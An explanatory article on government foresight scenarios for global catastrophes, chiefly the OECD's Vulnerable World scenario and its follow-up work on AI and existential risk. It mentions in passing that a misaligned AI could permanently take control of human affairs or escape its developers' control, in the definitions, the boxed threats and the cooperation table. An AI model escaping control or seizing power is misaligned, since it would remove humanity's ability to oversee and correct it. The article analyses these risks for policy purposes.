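# Government foresight scenarios for global catastrophes that demand near-flawless international collaboration

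## Foresight, scenarios and global catastrophic risks

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, intended to improve present decisions rather than to predict what will happen. Many governments and some international bodies have a small foresight unit. The best-known product of these units is the scenario, a coherent description of one possible future, usually one of a contrasting set. Many scenarios deal with ordinary policy matters such as tax, transport or migration, but a few deal with the survival of civilisation. Some of those assume that humanity will survive only if nearly everyone cooperates.

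The clearest case is Vulnerable World, one of three scenarios for 2035 published in 2021 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Cass-Beggs, Markle and colleagues in the OECD's foresight unit imagined threats that demand "near-perfect global collaboration", meaning that even one or a few defectors would be enough to bring about a catastrophe.

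### What counts as a global catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human welfare worldwide. One example is a pandemic that kills one person in ten, after which the survivors could rebuild. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A common example is the risk that a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, permanently takes control of human affairs. Most researchers treat existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks.

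The lower boundary for a global catastrophe is less settled. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, collects the competing thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, whose book on global catastrophic risks first defined the term, suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation raised the threshold to a tenth of the world's population, which is now the usual shorthand. Luke Kemp and colleagues propose a quarter, so that the term covers only events without historical precedent.

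The choice changes what counts. Covid-19 killed 7 million people by the lower count and perhaps 20 million by the higher one, so it can pass the Bostrom and Ćirković test while missing the 10 per cent test by a factor of about forty. The influenza of 1918 took at most 5.4 per cent of humanity. That leaves the Black Death and, much more doubtfully, a collapse in human numbers that some researchers link to the prehistoric eruption of Mount Toba in Indonesia. (Sundaram and Mani put the Black Death's toll at over half of the world's population, which looks too high; losses on that scale are usually estimates for Europe.)

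### Four descriptions of one outbreak

People often confuse scenarios with three other things that governments produce. To see the differences, suppose doctors in a port city report forty cases of an unknown respiratory virus.

A forecaster gives a probability, such as a 15 per cent chance that the virus kills more than a million people within eighteen months. The threshold and date are precise so that anyone can check the result later. One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but over hundreds of such questions, the events that a good forecaster rated at 15 per cent should happen about 15 per cent of the time.

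A scenario describes a possible future without giving its probability. One pandemic scenario might describe the world two years after an outbreak begins, when the virus has spread along shipping routes, countries with vaccine factories have stopped exporting, and the states that went without have stopped sharing samples of new variants. In another scenario from the same set, the vaccine might arrive early and half the public refuse it. Readers then stress-test their existing plans by asking how they would perform in each scenario. A scenario is not wrong if the virus dies out before it spreads. However, this means nobody can score it afterwards as they would a forecast, and a careless scenario may look much like a careful one.

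A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it should prepare for. For each one, officials set a reasonable worst case, the most severe version they consider plausible enough to plan for. For a pandemic, this might be half the population infected, 1% of those infected dying, and a fifth of all staff absent in the worst fortnight. Hospitals can use these figures to plan how many beds to find, and power companies to plan for the engineers they could lose, though nobody expects exactly this outcome. Officials often attach a likelihood as well, which is one reason people mistake the entries for forecasts. Because the worst case has to be "reasonable", registers leave out the most extreme cases, including global catastrophes.

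In a tabletop exercise, participants take official roles and decide how to respond to a simulated crisis as it unfolds. The person playing the health minister might learn that a neighbouring country has closed its border, and have to choose whether to do the same before anyone knows how deadly the virus is. A laboratory abroad might then ask for samples, and the trade ministry object. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what should change. A scenario may supply the setting, but the organisers mainly want to study the participants' choices, especially cases where two officials each assumed the other was in charge.

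Foresight units add to the confusion by doing several of these things at once. *Strategic Foresight in Geopolitics* (Kierzenkowski, 2026), a presentation to a European Economic and Social Committee hearing, describes the OECD unit's scenario work alongside crowd forecasting, which pools many people's estimates of an event's probability. One of the unit's current projects, on who would govern attempts to cool the Earth artificially, keeps the methods separate. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, is writing the scenarios, and the University of Leeds is running the crisis simulations.

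### Why the lack of precedent favours scenarios

A government can estimate the risk of a river flood from past floods. If a river has topped its flood wall five times in a century, the yearly chance is about 5 per cent, though engineers may adjust that estimate. Governments have almost no comparable record for global catastrophes, and an existential catastrophe, on most definitions, can happen only once.

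A long period without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance were the same every year, those 81 years would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with any annual risk from almost zero to about 3.6 per cent. At the higher rate, a nuclear attack within the next century would be close to certain. The technology relevant to engineered pandemics and misaligned AI is newer, so there are fewer years of evidence about those risks.

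Expert judgement can partly substitute for frequencies. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2020 book that Sundaram and Mani discuss, put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Ord attached "significant uncertainties" to these figures, and the risk researcher Seth Baum criticised them as subjective estimates that made too little use of the evidence. Such estimates can differ widely. For volcanoes, Ord gave 1 in 10,000, while Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani argued for 1 in 6, partly because Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe and they were estimating the recurrence of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation. Past eruptions left a geological record, but there is no such record of what one would do to a modern food system.

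These distinctions are easy to lose when an official document cites a figure. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cited an unnamed expert's estimate of a one in six chance of "self-inflicted extinction" this century. The expert was probably Ord. If so, the paraphrase is too narrow, because his estimate also includes disasters that people survive but never recover from, and a small risk from natural causes.

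Scenarios let a government think about such events without first agreeing on a number. They also help counter planners' tendency to prepare for the last emergency, which better data would not fix. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, give New Zealand as the example. Its pandemic plan concentrated on influenza, and before Covid-19 its decision makers had not considered the two measures that turned out to work best there, closing the border and running managed quarantine. Imagining a different virus might have led them to these measures sooner.

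But Covid-19 is also a reason not to rely too heavily on imagination. Experts had warned of a coronavirus pandemic ever since the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2004. Boyd and Wilson call Covid-19 a "black elephant", a disaster that specialists widely predicted and governments ignored. A scenario cannot correct that neglect if no senior official reads it.

Some decisions still require probabilities. A finance ministry with one budget and forty risks has to rank them. Boyd and Wilson fault the British risk register for not listing risks by expected loss. This is roughly the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, and nobody can calculate it from scenarios alone. The OECD now recommends using both scenarios and probabilities. Its *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* sets out a procedure that begins with horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of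 change, adds crowd forecasts and patent analysis, and then places the candidate risks in imagined "Risk-Worlds" to explore how they might interact.

### Who does the work

Five units come up repeatedly in this field. They differ mainly in how close they are to decision-makers, and one no longer exists.

The OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit is part of the Office of the Secretary-General and can persuade governments but not instruct them. As Kierzenkowski described it in January 2026, the unit builds up foresight within the OECD, helps member governments do their own, and brings foresight into global policy debates. Its recent toolkit for officials contains 25 possible disruptions between 2030 and 2050 and a five-step process that runs from challenging assumptions, through scenarios and stress tests, to an action plan.

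In Britain, the science advisers in the Government Office for Science are responsible for this work, under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean. The office advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet and convenes the expert group that advises ministers in an emergency. According to its *About us* page, it is operationally independent but administratively part of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Its foresight team is responsible for spreading long-term thinking through the civil service, according to the office's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*, and works with a separate foresight team in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government.

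Policy Horizons Canada is further from the centre of government. It reports through the senior civil servant at Employment and Social Development Canada, a large social-policy department, to that department's minister. Its steering committee partly makes up for this. The unit's *About Us* page lists a deputy secretary to the Cabinet as co-chair and members from the finance, health and foreign ministries and the signals intelligence agency. The unit does not comment publicly on government policy decisions. In February 2026 it published four scenarios about AI in *Foresight on AI*, with the usual warning that they "are not predictions or forecasts". However, its parent department faces a reduction of 780.5 million dollars a year by 2028–29, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), and it is unclear how much of that will fall on Policy Horizons.

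Singapore has put its foresight unit closest to power. The Centre for Strategic Futures is in the Futures Directorate of the Strategy Group, which is part of the Prime Minister's Office, and it trains other public officers through courses at the Civil Service College, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The centre is small. Fourteen people signed its season's greeting in December 2025, in which it also promised a book on foresight methods for 2026 (Centre for Strategic Futures, 2025).

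The American unit, probably the most widely read of the five, is the one that has closed. The Strategic Futures Group was part of the National Intelligence Council, the body of senior analysts that brings together the views of the US intelligence agencies. Its main task was to produce *Global Trends*, a public report issued every four years and timed for the start of a presidential term. On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that the group would close. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported the decision as part of a reorganisation that would reduce the staff of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to about 1,300, from nearly 2,000 in February.

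ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation gives the official reasons. Gabbard's team reviewed a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". The *Fact Sheet* quotes nothing from the draft, so outsiders cannot judge the charge. It also calls the group a "long-range forecasting arm", although ODNI's *National Intelligence Council* page says the purpose of *Global Trends* is "not to offer a specific prediction of the world". Reports on long-term trends will often conflict with the priorities of whoever is in office, and if that counts against them, a unit that writes them is hard to keep.

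There is no public sign of a revival. The National Intelligence Council survives in reduced form. The intelligence historian Tom Griffin writes in *Estimating the estimators* that it moved to ODNI headquarters and that several of its senior staff left in June 2026. The Senate confirmed Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, the following month. MeriTalk's *Clayton Says ODNI Should Act as ‘Board of Directors’ Over Intel Community* reported that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked at his hearing for the return of three centres that the reorganisation had folded into the rest of the office. The Strategic Futures Group was not among them, and Clayton promised only an assessment. ODNI's legally required *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) mainly covers the next twelve months, whereas the last *Global Trends* looked ahead to 2040.

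### How far official risk assessments go

Outside the foresight units, the officials who assess national risks have been slow to include the most extreme ones. In 2021, Boyd and Wilson found that New Zealand kept its risk register secret and that its public resilience strategy focused heavily on earthquakes, tsunamis and other natural hazards. Britain published its register, but the version they read covered nuclear attack without nuclear winter (the global cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities could cause) and mentioned AI only once, in passing. Registers rely mostly on historical data, but the rarest events could do by far the most damage, so Boyd and Wilson thought such lists might "omit almost all the risk". Britain has issued new editions since then, so the details are dated, but the reasoning still applies to any register based on past events.

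Sundaram and Mani's 2025 review found only patchy progress. Governments and international bodies still mostly deal with one hazard at a time, under rules that often lack means of enforcement. Sundaram and Mani consider governance relatively advanced for biological threats and nuclear war, but even there they could not establish whether anyone plans for outcomes on a globally catastrophic scale. The main exception they cite is the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires national disaster planners to assess risks that could seriously harm civilisation. The Act names severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies. The researchers note that it is unclear how Congress arrived at that list.

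## The OECD's Vulnerable World scenario

Vulnerable World appears in the OECD's *Global Scenarios 2035* (2021), a report about the future of the OECD itself. The organisation turned sixty that year, and its outgoing Secretary-General, Ángel Gurría, wrote in the preface that he hoped the scenarios would open a period of "reflection and decision-making". The questions that follow each scenario are therefore about what the OECD could contribute, and hardly at all about how to stop a pandemic or control an AI system. The report also carries the usual disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily those of member countries, so it does not commit any government to the view that survival may depend on near-perfect collaboration.

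### How the unit made the scenarios

The work took several months in 2020 and 2021. It began with a horizon scan for changes that could disrupt global collaboration over the next fifteen years. The foresight unit sorted these changes into six groups: the effectiveness and alliances of states, common risks to humanity, shifts in economic value and social values, the influence of non-state actors, cross-border digital links, and the resources that a digital and green economy needs.

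Cass-Beggs and colleagues then designed each scenario to break one or two assumptions that could mislead the OECD. This method is good at unsettling people, but it depends heavily on which assumptions the authors choose. Many foresight units instead pick two critical uncertainties at this stage, meaning factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose future course is unknown, and cross them to get four scenarios. Readers can then at least see which combinations the authors considered. The OECD's three scenarios have no such grid, and the report warns that they are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

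The unit first shared the scenarios outside the OECD in October 2020, at the annual meeting of its Government Foresight Community. Over 200 practitioners from 38 countries attended. The unit then explored longer versions with subject experts and two partner units, the US Strategic Futures Group and Policy Horizons Canada. Students from Emlyon business school, Oxford and the University of Denver contributed at various stages.

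Finally, the unit held workshops with OECD ambassadors (who represent member states), senior managers, staff and outside bodies such as development foundations. It asked participants what the scenarios implied for global collaboration, what challenges and opportunities they raised for the OECD, and what one new step the OECD could take immediately. The ideas for action at the end of the report came out of these discussions. Cass-Beggs and colleagues call the consultations informal and do not record who proposed what or where participants disagreed, so it is hard to tell how much support each idea had.

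### From solved emissions to new dangers

The story starts with good news. Investment and scientific collaboration during Covid-19 set off a surge of innovation in the 2020s, and attention then turns to climate change. Governments fail to sustain an agreement on emissions, so the world falls back on technology. Public subsidies and low interest rates help at first, but private companies soon lead the energy transition. By 2035 renewable energy, electricity storage and carbon removal have stabilised greenhouse gas emissions, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues treat catastrophic climate change as no longer an immediate danger. (This is a little loose. Stable emissions would go on warming the planet until they fell to roughly net zero.)

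Voters and politicians then become complacent about biodiversity, deforestation and overfishing because the best-understood environmental problem appears to be solved. Soils and water supplies deteriorate. A collapse of natural pollination could coincide with new diseases from animals, and nobody has a technical fix for either.

The same surge of innovation creates other dangers. Major powers race each other in AI and quantum computing for fear of falling behind. Gene editing becomes so cheap that amateurs make deadly pathogens in home laboratories. Huge satellite networks bring almost everyone online but crowd low Earth orbit. Non-state groups can build new kinds of weapons of mass destruction.

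Politics also gets worse. Automated production meets basic material needs but concentrates wealth and power and leaves many people without work. Disinformation splits citizens into groups that no longer agree on basic facts. An annex to the OECD's *Global Scenarios 2035* adds that multilateral institutions are "becoming defunct" because countries are busy with regional and domestic crises, while trust in the private sector has risen because of its success with emissions. Governments therefore need to cooperate more while becoming less able to agree, including on how to keep AI aligned with human values. Because one actor with modest resources could now push civilisation towards collapse, *Global Scenarios 2035* concludes that some policy areas require unanimity and much deeper intrusions on national sovereignty.

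By the scenario's end in 2035, no global catastrophe has happened and no new institution has tried to prevent one. Readers learn why cooperation would be difficult, but never see a state refuse an inspection or a government decide how to respond. The scenario includes no specific arrangement for cooperation, so anyone who wants to test one has to design it first.

A box in the report describes three of the dangers in more detail:

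- **Engineered pandemics.** Someone could design a pathogen to kill more people than any natural disease has, and release it deliberately or by accident. Genetic engineering costs far less than a nuclear weapons programme, so many more people could attempt it.
- **Kessler syndrome.** One satellite collision produces debris that causes further collisions. The chain reaction could wreck much of the world's communications almost overnight and delay asteroid mining and settlement beyond Earth.
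- **Unaligned AI.** If machines surpassed the human brain at learning and at improving themselves, humanity could lose control of its future. The authors note that no existing safeguard could guarantee that a superintelligent system would share human interests.

Of these dangers, engineered pandemics and misaligned AI are much stronger candidates for existential risk than Kessler syndrome, which by itself is almost certainly not one. Losing satellites would be enormously expensive, but people would still have cables and radio masts, and debris in the lowest orbits gradually falls back to Earth.

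### The assumptions behind the three scenarios

In Multitrack World, countries have split into several clusters with separate digital systems and little trust in each other. The scenario challenges the assumption that globalisation will continue, or that the world will divide in two with all OECD members on the same side. In Virtual Worlds, most human interaction happens in a shared virtual reality that technology companies run and states regulate. This scenario challenges the belief that virtual life will remain marginal and that technology companies will stay minor players in world politics.

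Vulnerable World challenges the assumption that future problems will resemble past ones and that the world can "muddle through with limited global co-operation". This assumption is much harder to check than the other two, which can be checked by measuring trade between blocs or sales of headsets. It depends on a causal question: how much cooperation is enough to avoid a catastrophe that has never happened. A world that is muddling through successfully may look the same as one that has only been lucky so far.

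### How the American scenarios for 2040 differed

The US National Intelligence Council had published five scenarios of its own in *Global Trends 2040* two months earlier, mainly to tell American policymakers about threats to the United States. New Security Beat's *Today's Top Global Scenarios Share Similarities and Noteworthy Differences, Including Beijing's Role* compares the two sets. An American development official and three OECD staff wrote it. One of the OECD staff, Alanna Markle, had co-written the OECD scenarios, so the comparison is informed but not independent.

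They found considerable overlap between the American and OECD scenarios. The American scenario Separate Silos, with its self-sufficient economic and security blocs, is close to Multitrack World. A World Adrift resembles Vulnerable World in its weak institutions, divided societies and neglected environmental problems, but these arise from slow growth and political paralysis in the West, without a technological boom.

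The American and OECD scenarios differ mainly on China and existential risk. China's power is prominent in three of the American scenarios, while the OECD is more concerned about private companies. The article's claim that the OECD scenarios name no specific countries is slightly too strong, since the annex puts the United States and China at the head of rival clusters. The contrast is sharper on existential risk, because only the OECD built a whole scenario around threats that could end humanity's prospects. The American scenarios deal mostly with familiar dangers such as wars between states and broken supply chains.

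Cooperation succeeds in another American scenario, Tragedy and Mobilization. After a global food catastrophe kills many people, a coalition led by the European Union and China rebuilds international institutions. Many real institutions, including the United Nations, also began after disasters. Governments in Vulnerable World cannot count on learning this way, because they might not survive the first disaster.

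### What became of the proposals

Cass-Beggs and colleagues listed possible actions under five headings: the OECD's purpose, values, membership, operations and readiness for uncertainty. Many were modest, such as hiring more people from non-member countries or holding some global meetings in virtual reality. Two bolder options were an OECD body for existential risks and a "committee for the future", which would advocate for future generations and counter short-term pressures. The team stressed that these were examples and were not meant to pre-empt any decision.

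Neither body seems to exist. The OECD does not mention them in its account of the foresight unit's later projects, and no follow-up to either proposal can be found elsewhere.

The nearest thing to the existential-risk body was a project called Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks, which the foresight unit was running by October 2022. As part of the project, the unit and the OECD's AI team held a closed workshop with eleven outside experts, including staff from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. According to the OECD (2023) summary, the experts agreed that AI could produce critical and possibly existential risks that merited governments' attention. They also wanted the OECD to act as a neutral authority on the level of risk. The workshop took place about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the unit was not simply following the public excitement. It is also the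 clearest link between the scenario and later work, since Cass-Beggs still led the unit and the workshop took up one of the scenario's three boxed threats.

The initiative appears to have continued under a milder name, Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Transformations, which covers benefits as well as risks. The OECD gives no reason for the change. It may have been diplomatic, since the OECD works by consensus and its members will find it easier to agree on "transformations" than on human extinction.

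Some of the money came from outside government. Open Philanthropy, an American funder long interested in AI risk, recommended a grant of €720,000 to Longview Philanthropy for a joint project with the OECD on policies to reduce existential risks from AI. Hamish Hobbs, who attended the 2022 workshop as Longview's policy adviser, was later first author of an OECD paper on AI scenarios.

The committee for the future has an even weaker successor. In February 2025 the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, announced an Expert Group on Strategic Foresight with two co-chairs and ten members. According to the McGuinness Institute, a New Zealand think tank, the group reflects on new foresight topics and methods and on how the OECD applies them. The group may improve the unit's work, but it does not give future generations an advocate in OECD decisions.

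#### The framework on emerging critical risks

The most concrete product is a procedure for national governments to manage emerging risks. The OECD's High Level Risk Forum brings together officials who manage national risks, and the agenda for its June 2023 meeting lists the foresight unit as a speaker on emerging risks (OECD, 2023). The next item was a proposal for an OECD-wide framework to manage emerging risks. The OECD published the framework in 2024 and says the forum's members welcomed it as a "methodological tool".

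The OECD's *Framework on management of emerging critical risks* has seven steps. A government identifies new risks, assesses them and shares the information, and checks whether its existing arrangements could cope. It then ranks possible improvements, tests them in exercises, writes adaptable plans, and builds the changes into policy and budgets.

This is sensible advice, but a government could follow most of it alone. The definition of a critical risk depends on likelihood and "national significance", but in Vulnerable World a country may prepare well and still suffer from what happens elsewhere. The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* rates countries against the seven steps on a five-level scale, and its description of the top level includes closer cooperation with international partners.

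Its four case studies also show how far ordinary practice is from what the scenario requires. Israel scored best, with regular exercises and a national risk assessment that binds every ministry. Ireland was good at spotting new risks but held no regular exercises on them. The US Department of Homeland Security had no single office responsible for comprehensive risk assessment and struggled most with unprecedented risks. South Korea had added emerging risks to its national drills, but the examples were electric vehicle fires and crowd disasters.

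Another project comes closer to the scenario's question about new systems of global collaboration. The OECD says its regulatory policy staff, supported by its foresight unit, set out to map the multilateral institutions and agreements that already deal with global risks from new technologies, and to write guidance on how regulators could work together. Guidance for regulators is still much less demanding than the unanimity the scenario calls for.

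#### Later work on AI

The OECD gave AI more sustained attention than the other boxed threats. In July 2023 it launched an Expert Group on AI Futures, run jointly by its AI and foresight teams. The group reviewed about 250 sources and listed 17 benefits, 36 risks and 68 policy actions. It then cut each list to ten through a survey of members and further discussion. The OECD published the results in November 2024 in *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*.

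The final ten risks include races that leave too little investment in safety, harm from misaligned AI, and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries. This kept the scenario's main concerns about AI on the OECD's agenda, though in calmer language. The OECD's summary, *AI's potential futures*, acknowledges that misalignment could have catastrophic consequences. To address racing, it proposes that governments collaborate on global safety standards, which could do a lot of good even if some states didn't take part.

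The unit returned to scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which describes four paths for AI progress, from a stall to an acceleration. Dexter Docherty had also co-written Vulnerable World. The new paper covers how capable AI might become and leaves AI's effects for later analysis. It contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* page.

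Cass-Beggs left the OECD in 2022. He now runs the Global AI Risks Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, according to the OECD's *Duncan Cass-Beggs* page. The scenario did not propose an institution, but he has done so at CIGI. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs and Clare, recommends an international treaty with separate protocols for particular dangers from advanced AI. Cass-Beggs has also kept working with governments. In 2025, CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office ran a scenario exercise on AI and national security, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

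His former partners in Ottawa also took up the subject. Policy Horizons Canada's *Global Existential Risks* (2023) ends with the question of how governments should divide limited money and attention among threats with very different likelihoods and timescales. No public evidence shows that the OECD scenario prompted the report. Interest in existential risk was growing in many places, so the influence of any one report is hard to isolate.

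### How the scenario looks in 2026

Although Vulnerable World was never a forecast, it is still worth asking whether its authors prepared readers for the right things.

The scenario was most accurate about AI. In 2021 it described a race between major powers without globally recognised safeguards, when Britain's risk register barely mentioned the technology. That race is now evident, and there is still no binding worldwide safety standard for advanced AI. Progress has also been quick. Experts at the 2022 workshop thought an important milestone towards human-level general AI would be systems that act directly in the world on people's behalf, for example through the internet. Companies now sell such agents widely.

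The scenario was less accurate about who would hold power. In it, AI gives people with modest resources the means to threaten everyone. So far, the most advanced systems have come from a small number of companies in a few countries. The workshop experts had warned of this concentration in 2022, and the OECD's 2024 work on AI futures treats it as a major risk. Power could still spread, because a system that costs billions to develop may be cheap to copy once its developer publishes it.

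The environmental half of the scenario has not happened. Renewable energy did become much cheaper, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached new records in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the scenario, success leads to complacency. Political attention has weakened without that success, and in January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement for the second time.

For the other two boxed threats, exposure has grown but the disaster has not happened. The number of working satellites has roughly tripled since 2021 without a runaway series of collisions. Biotechnology has continued to get cheaper, and no one is confirmed to have started a pandemic with an engineered pathogen. This record is compatible with the scenario, but also with much lower risks than the authors feared.

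The largest omission is conflict between states. In Vulnerable World, institutions decay because governments are overwhelmed by problems at home, and the great powers compete mainly over technology. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 damaged cooperation in a different way, as did the lapse in February 2026 of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Institutions do look weak, as the scenario anticipated. In a survey for the United Nations' *Global Risk Report*, people from government, business, civil society and academia identified 11 risks as both very important and among those that multilateral institutions were least prepared for. Most respondents thought joint action by governments was one of the best remedies, but supporting it in a survey doesn't commit anyone to act.

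Much of this looks more like Multitrack World, especially since the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022. The OECD said the scenarios were not mutually exclusive, but it never wrote one in which the dangers of Vulnerable World arise in a world already divided into hostile blocs. The closest it came was one line in the annex that gives Multitrack World an accelerating AI arms race and a high risk that someone develops general AI without adequate safeguards.

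## Does any threat require near-flawless collaboration?

If the dangers of Vulnerable World arose in a world already divided into hostile blocs, near-flawless collaboration would be very unlikely. So it matters whether humanity would really need it. The OECD's argument that it would takes up only two paragraphs of the scenario. Cass-Beggs and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. A few large actors caused most of the harm from earlier threats, such as greenhouse gas emissions and nuclear arms, so imperfect cooperation was enough to avert the worst.
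2. New technology, such as self-improving AI, lets a single actor with fairly modest resources tip civilisation towards collapse.
3. A country's traditional strengths, such as its education, army and technology, do little to protect it.
4. Some policy areas therefore require unanimity, and states must accept much deeper limits on their sovereignty than most would have tolerated before.

The argument moves from actors to states without much explanation. If an amateur with a home laboratory can start a pandemic, all governments must agree to prevent it and also be able to stop everyone within their borders. Not every government needs to agree if only a handful of states or companies can build the dangerous technology.

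### Weakest links, best shots and summed efforts

Economists commonly sort problems like these by whether the result depends on the smallest effort, the largest effort or the sum of all efforts. Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) illustrates the first kind, the weakest-link problem, with a low-lying circular island where each citizen owns a slice and builds the sea wall along its edge. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so everyone's safety depends on whoever builds least. In a best-shot problem, only the greatest single effort counts. Hirshleifer's example was a ring of missile batteries firing at one incoming warhead, where one hit is enough. In a summed-effort problem, the contributions add up, so one participant can make up for another.

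Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied these categories to global problems. Barrett also discussed mutual restraint, where states have to agree not to do something. The five threats below fit the categories fairly well, though two involve more than one kind of task.

| Threat | What has to happen | Kind of task | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Total emissions fall to net zero | Summed effort | The large emitters first, and eventually nearly everyone |
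| Asteroid on course for Earth | Someone deflects it | Best shot | One capable space agency |
| Infectious disease (eradication) | Transmission stops everywhere | Weakest link | Every country where the disease circulates |
| Engineered pandemic | Nobody releases the pathogen | Weakest link | Everyone able to make it |
| | Someone develops a vaccine | Best shot | One good laboratory |
| Misaligned AI | Nobody builds a system that escapes control | Weakest link | Every developer able to build one |
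| | Someone finds a reliable way to align AI | Best shot | One research group |

Solving the best-shot part can make the weakest-link part easier. If a vaccine is ready within weeks, the release of a pathogen may be survivable. A reliable alignment method would not help as automatically, because every capable developer would still have to use it, and those in a hurry might skip it if it slowed them down.

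### What near-perfect means in numbers

Suppose a ban works only if all 193 members of the United Nations comply, and each complies with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all comply is *p*¹⁹³. At *p* = 0.99, which would be an excellent record for most treaties, this is only about 14 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, *p* would have to be about 0.9995, which means each state would have roughly a one in 1,800 chance of defecting.

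The answer depends heavily on how many actors could cause the catastrophe. If there are five, each must comply with a probability of about 0.98 for a 90 per cent chance that none defects. If there are 10,000 laboratories, the same target allows each only about one chance in 95,000 of defecting. The risk also accumulates over time. If the five actors each comply with probability 0.98 every year, the chance of ten years without a defection is about 36 per cent.

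States do not decide independently. Governments copy each other, and a war or a financial crisis can push many of them out of compliance together. If each state still complies 99 per cent of the time, clustered defections leave more periods in which nobody defects. In the extreme case where all 193 states always act alike, the chance of full compliance is 99 per cent. Ten defectors are no worse than one if one is enough to cause the catastrophe. Rivalry could make full compliance less likely if one state's restraint tempts another to take advantage of it. Contagion also makes it less likely when it draws in states that would otherwise have complied, because it lowers their average reliability.

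States also differ in how likely they are to comply. If 192 of them comply with probability 0.9999 and one with probability 0.5, the chance of full compliance is about 49 per cent, and almost all of the risk of failure comes from that one state. Diplomats would do better to concentrate on its government than to seek further promises from the rest.

The calculation so far assumes that every defection causes a catastrophe. If only one in a hundred did, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 14 to 98 per cent, even if states defected just as often.

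### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

The scenario shares its name with an argument the philosopher Nick Bostrom published two years earlier. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that if technological development continues, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

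In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade.

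Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could ban physics research and confiscate glass, but students would still work out the secret and plenty of glass would remain. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Nobody knew that before physicists investigated, so Bostrom considers it luck that bombs are hard to make.

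Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, and they need quite different amounts of cooperation:

- **Easy nukes.** Small groups can cause mass destruction. In the worst cases a single person is enough, so prevention has to be almost perfect.
- **Safe first strike.** A few powerful states have strong incentives to attack first. Those states must restrain themselves, and most others have little influence.
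- **Worse global warming.** Very many people each do a little damage. It is tolerable if some of them escape the rules.
- **Surprising strangelets.** A technology carries a hidden risk, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. Even perfectly coordinated actors would go ahead, because they would wrongly believe that it was safe.

Bostrom argues that reducing the number of malicious people would do surprisingly little to lower the risk from easy nukes. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, a range of almost four orders of magnitude. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is similarly uncertain. Halving the number of would-be attackers changes that number by only about a third of an order of magnitude, so he estimates that it would cut the risk by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent.

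In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom concludes that a general defence against technologies that could devastate civilisation would require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officials investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about 140 dollars per person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

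Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question. He acknowledges that such a system could entrench a tyranny, and he does not weigh its benefits against its dangers. His argument also does not strictly require unanimity, since a sufficiently dominant superpower could impose the safeguards on everyone else. Other countries would then have to trust one government instead of collaborating near-flawlessly, and many people would find that worse.

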